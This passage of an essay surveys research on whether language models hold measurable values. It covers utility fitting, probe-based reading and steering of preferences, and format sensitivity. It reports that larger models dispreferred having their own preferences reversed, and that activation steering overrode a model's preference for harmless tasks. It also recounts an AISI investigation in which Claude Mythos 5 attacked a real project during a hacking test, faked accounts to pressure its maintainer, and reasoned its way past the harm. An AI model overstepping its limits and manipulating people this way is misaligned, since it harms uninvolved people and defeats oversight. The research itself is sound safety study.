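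Another result is relevant to Bostrom's argument that agents have a reason to preserve their goals. Mazeika and colleagues added outcomes in which the model's own preference between two things would later be reversed. Larger models tended to rate these outcomes lower when the preference to be reversed was stronger. The researchers note that this doesn't show the models would resist attempts to change them.

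### Reading the utilities and rewriting them

A utility function can describe a model's choices well without being represented inside the model. Mazeika and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to predict each outcome's utility from the activations that its description produced. The probes worked better in larger models, where their predictions explained the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The activations therefore contained information about utility in a form that a linear probe could read. But as with other probes, accuracy alone doesn't show that the model used this information to choose.

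Mazeika and colleagues tried to rewrite the preferences of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using ordinary further training rather than the probes. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having a larger model answer each question as six different Americans, with profiles drawn from census data, and then trained the small model to match the assembly's votes. The training objective also penalised changes to the small model's activations on general text, to preserve its other abilities.

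The model agreed with the majority of the assembly on 73.2 per cent of the test questions before training and 90.6 per cent afterwards. On the open questions, it chose its highest-utility option 36.6 per cent of the time before training and 30.0 per cent afterwards, so the link between its utilities and its free answers weakened somewhat but did not disappear.

The model's stated preferences did change, but the test was fairly easy. Each question compared two of 373 outcomes, and the researchers split the questions, rather than the outcomes, into training and test sets. On average, each outcome appeared in about 55 of the 10,196 training questions. The model could therefore do well by learning how popular each outcome was and using that to compare pairs it had not seen. Its political preferences also moved in the intended direction, which suggests some wider effect.

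The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the network has a separable goal component. Training adjusted the network's weights until its answers changed, but nobody identified which weight changes produced the new preferences. The result is equally compatible with a separate goal component and with values spread through the whole network.

### Changing the format of the question

Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. To compare how much a model valued different lives, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people from each country and fitted the curve

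*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the number of lives. They calculated that GPT-4o would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

A ratio like this can come from a small difference in utility. If two countries have the same *a* and their values of *b* differ by *d*, the exchange rate is e^(*d*/*a*). With *d* = 0.46, it is about 10 to 1 if *a* = 0.2 and about 100 to 1 if *a* = 0.1. A model whose utilities depended little on the number of lives would have a small *a*, so its exchange rates would look extreme even if it only slightly favoured one country.

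Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (*Randomness, Not Representation*, 2025) suspected that the result depended on forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from every pair of the same 11 countries, in both orders. When all four available answers favoured one side, the model again ranked some countries above others. When a fifth, neutral answer was available, the model chose it in 100 per cent of the comparisons.

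The same study found that smaller changes also shifted models' answers. The researchers gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the order of the possible answers, or whether the model replied with a number or the full text. The average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between the human populations of different countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

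Khan and colleagues also tested models' preferences without asking them to state opinions. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked models to compare the two versions. Requiring a model to explain its reasoning first significantly changed the ratings on three of the six pairs of values. Asking it to answer as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a careers adviser also significantly changed the ratings on three of the six.

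Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They translated their questions into six other languages, introduced spelling mistakes, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options, and inserted the questions into long records of programming work. For both GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, the utilities stayed strongly correlated across these variations. But none of the variations added a neutral answer.

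Utilities measured with two question formats can also correlate highly across hundreds of outcomes even if a model's ranking of similar outcomes depends on the format. Suppose that true utilities have a standard deviation of 1 and each format adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The two sets of measured utilities would have a correlation of 0.96. But if two outcomes differed by only 0.1 in true utility, each format would rank them in the wrong order 36 per cent of the time.

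The two studies also partly agree about indifference. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that when GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to choose "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". They treated this as a way of expressing indifference in a format that doesn't allow it, and they averaged over both orders, which turned it into an even split. This made the fitted utilities better at predicting the models' other choices.

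GPT-4o's ranking of countries persisted in both studies when the researchers presented the options in both orders, so a habit of choosing the first option doesn't explain it. Perhaps the model has a slight preference that decides its answer when it must choose, and a stronger tendency to treat lives as equal when it can. A person who had absorbed a prejudice but sincerely believed in equality might answer in the same way. Neither format is a better guide to the model's real values, and predicting how it would distribute medicine would require testing it on that task. The objection only slightly weakens the finding that large models have consistent preferences among very different outcomes, but it considerably weakens the idea that a single fitted function describes a model's values wherever it acts.

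### A direction for preferred tasks

More recent work has looked for an internal representation of preference that affects which task a model chooses. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to do. The tasks included ordinary requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. They fitted utilities to the choices using the same method as Mazeika and colleagues, then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activations.

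On tasks the probes had not seen, the correlation between predicted and fitted utility was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. It fell to 0.83 and 0.87 when the tasks were on a subject absent from the probe's training. Because a probe might only learn which kinds of task a model usually prefers, the researchers trained another probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that represents what a passage is about. This probe predicted the utilities less well.

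They then steered Gemma by adding the first probe's direction to the activations at the words describing one task and subtracting it at the words describing the other. Depending on the strength and sign of the edit, the model chose a given task from 1 to 99 per cent of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless, so it could overcome the preference for harmless tasks that developers usually train hard to instil.

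The direction in Gemma is probably not a goal in the sense of something that determines which tasks are worth doing, although it passes the test of reading and at first seems to pass the test of redirection. In Greenblatt's imagined agent, the goal is the probe *w*, and the direction behaves more like the scores that *w* produces. Raising the score of one option would make that agent choose it, but the agent would still score the next set of options in the usual way. Replacing the goal would require changing whatever gives tasks their scores.

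Changing the character does alter the scores. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and wrote a harmless request on the same subject for each. They gave Gemma each request with a reply that fulfilled it, first as the ordinary assistant and then with an instruction to play an evil character. The table shows the average score for the harmful version minus the average for the harmless one.

| Probe | As the assistant | As the evil character |
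|---|---|---|
| Trained on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Trained on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

A probe of Gemma's activations, trained only on the assistant's choices, rated harmful replies as better when Gemma played an evil character. A probe of a text encoder given the same words did not reverse its ranking of the replies. This suggests that the assistant and the evil character use some of the same machinery to represent how good an option is, but with different values.

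Steering experiments support the same interpretation. The direction found in the assistant controlled choices under all six other characters the researchers tried, moving the average probability of choosing the steered task from about 5 to 95 per cent. When Gemma answered open questions, the same edit made the evil character more evil and a contrarian character more contrarian, but it did not make the assistant evil. If the direction had contained the assistant's own values, strengthening it should have made every character more like the assistant.

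The sharing is far from complete. The evil character's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's preferences and +0.24 with the predictions of the assistant's probe. The probe is clearly a better predictor than the assistant's preferences, but it accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation. Gilg and colleagues also found that several unrelated directions could predict a model's preferences, so the one they studied is not necessarily the only place where Gemma represents them.

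A probe could read the preferences of Qwen, the larger model, but steering with the probe's direction did not control Qwen's choices as it did Gemma's. Further training had turned another version of Qwen into a sadist. The assistant's probe predicted almost none of the sadist's preferences, and a probe trained on the sadist did no better with the assistant. A smaller model might have to use the same representations for many characters because it has less room to keep them separate.

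The probe's failure on the sadist matters because the sadist's preferences came from training, not from an instruction. Developers who worry about a model's standing dispositions need to know whether a probe built on the original model will still work after training has changed those dispositions. It didn't for this model, but Gilg and colleagues found some transfer in a much smaller Llama model with several trained characters, so training doesn't always prevent a probe from transferring.

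### Judging an attack and carrying it out

In the Gemma experiments, the model only had to choose between two short tasks. During a long task, a model may not act on the judgments it would express if asked. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

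In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's October 2026 investigation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation. They started from a summary of the model's earlier work, of the kind models use to continue a long task, and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the attack.

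With about four added facts, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. But its attack rate did not fall, and even with all 16 facts it continued the attack in every sample. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" as well reduced this to 3 of 25 samples. The explicit prohibition therefore had a large effect on the model's behavior, while the facts changed its moral judgment without changing what it did.

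A model may recognise that an action is wrong without this recognition guiding what it does. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that better moral understanding will lead to better conduct. Some philosophers hold that a sincere moral judgment always provides some motivation. They could reply that the model's answers were not sincere judgments, or that a stronger motive outweighed them. Either way, asking a model whether an action is wrong is a poor test of whether the model will do it. Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently attacked when they said that attacking would cause harm.

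The experiment doesn't locate a goal inside the model, because Järviniemi and colleagues relied on its actions, answers and written reasoning, and several internal arrangements could have produced the same results. The model might have represented the harm but given it too little weight. It might not have considered the harm until someone asked, since in many attacks it didn't mention the possibility in its reasoning. Or it might have believed something different while it was working, since it often wrote that the maintainer was only a simulated part of the test.

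If that belief was genuine, the failure would resemble that of Levine's pizza drone, which had a bad map. But the model's reasons were often plainly invalid. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. They call this motivated reasoning, and tentatively suggest that the motive was to complete the assigned task. If they are right, the drive to finish the task also influenced what the model believed about the maintainer, and giving it correct information would not have been enough to stop it.
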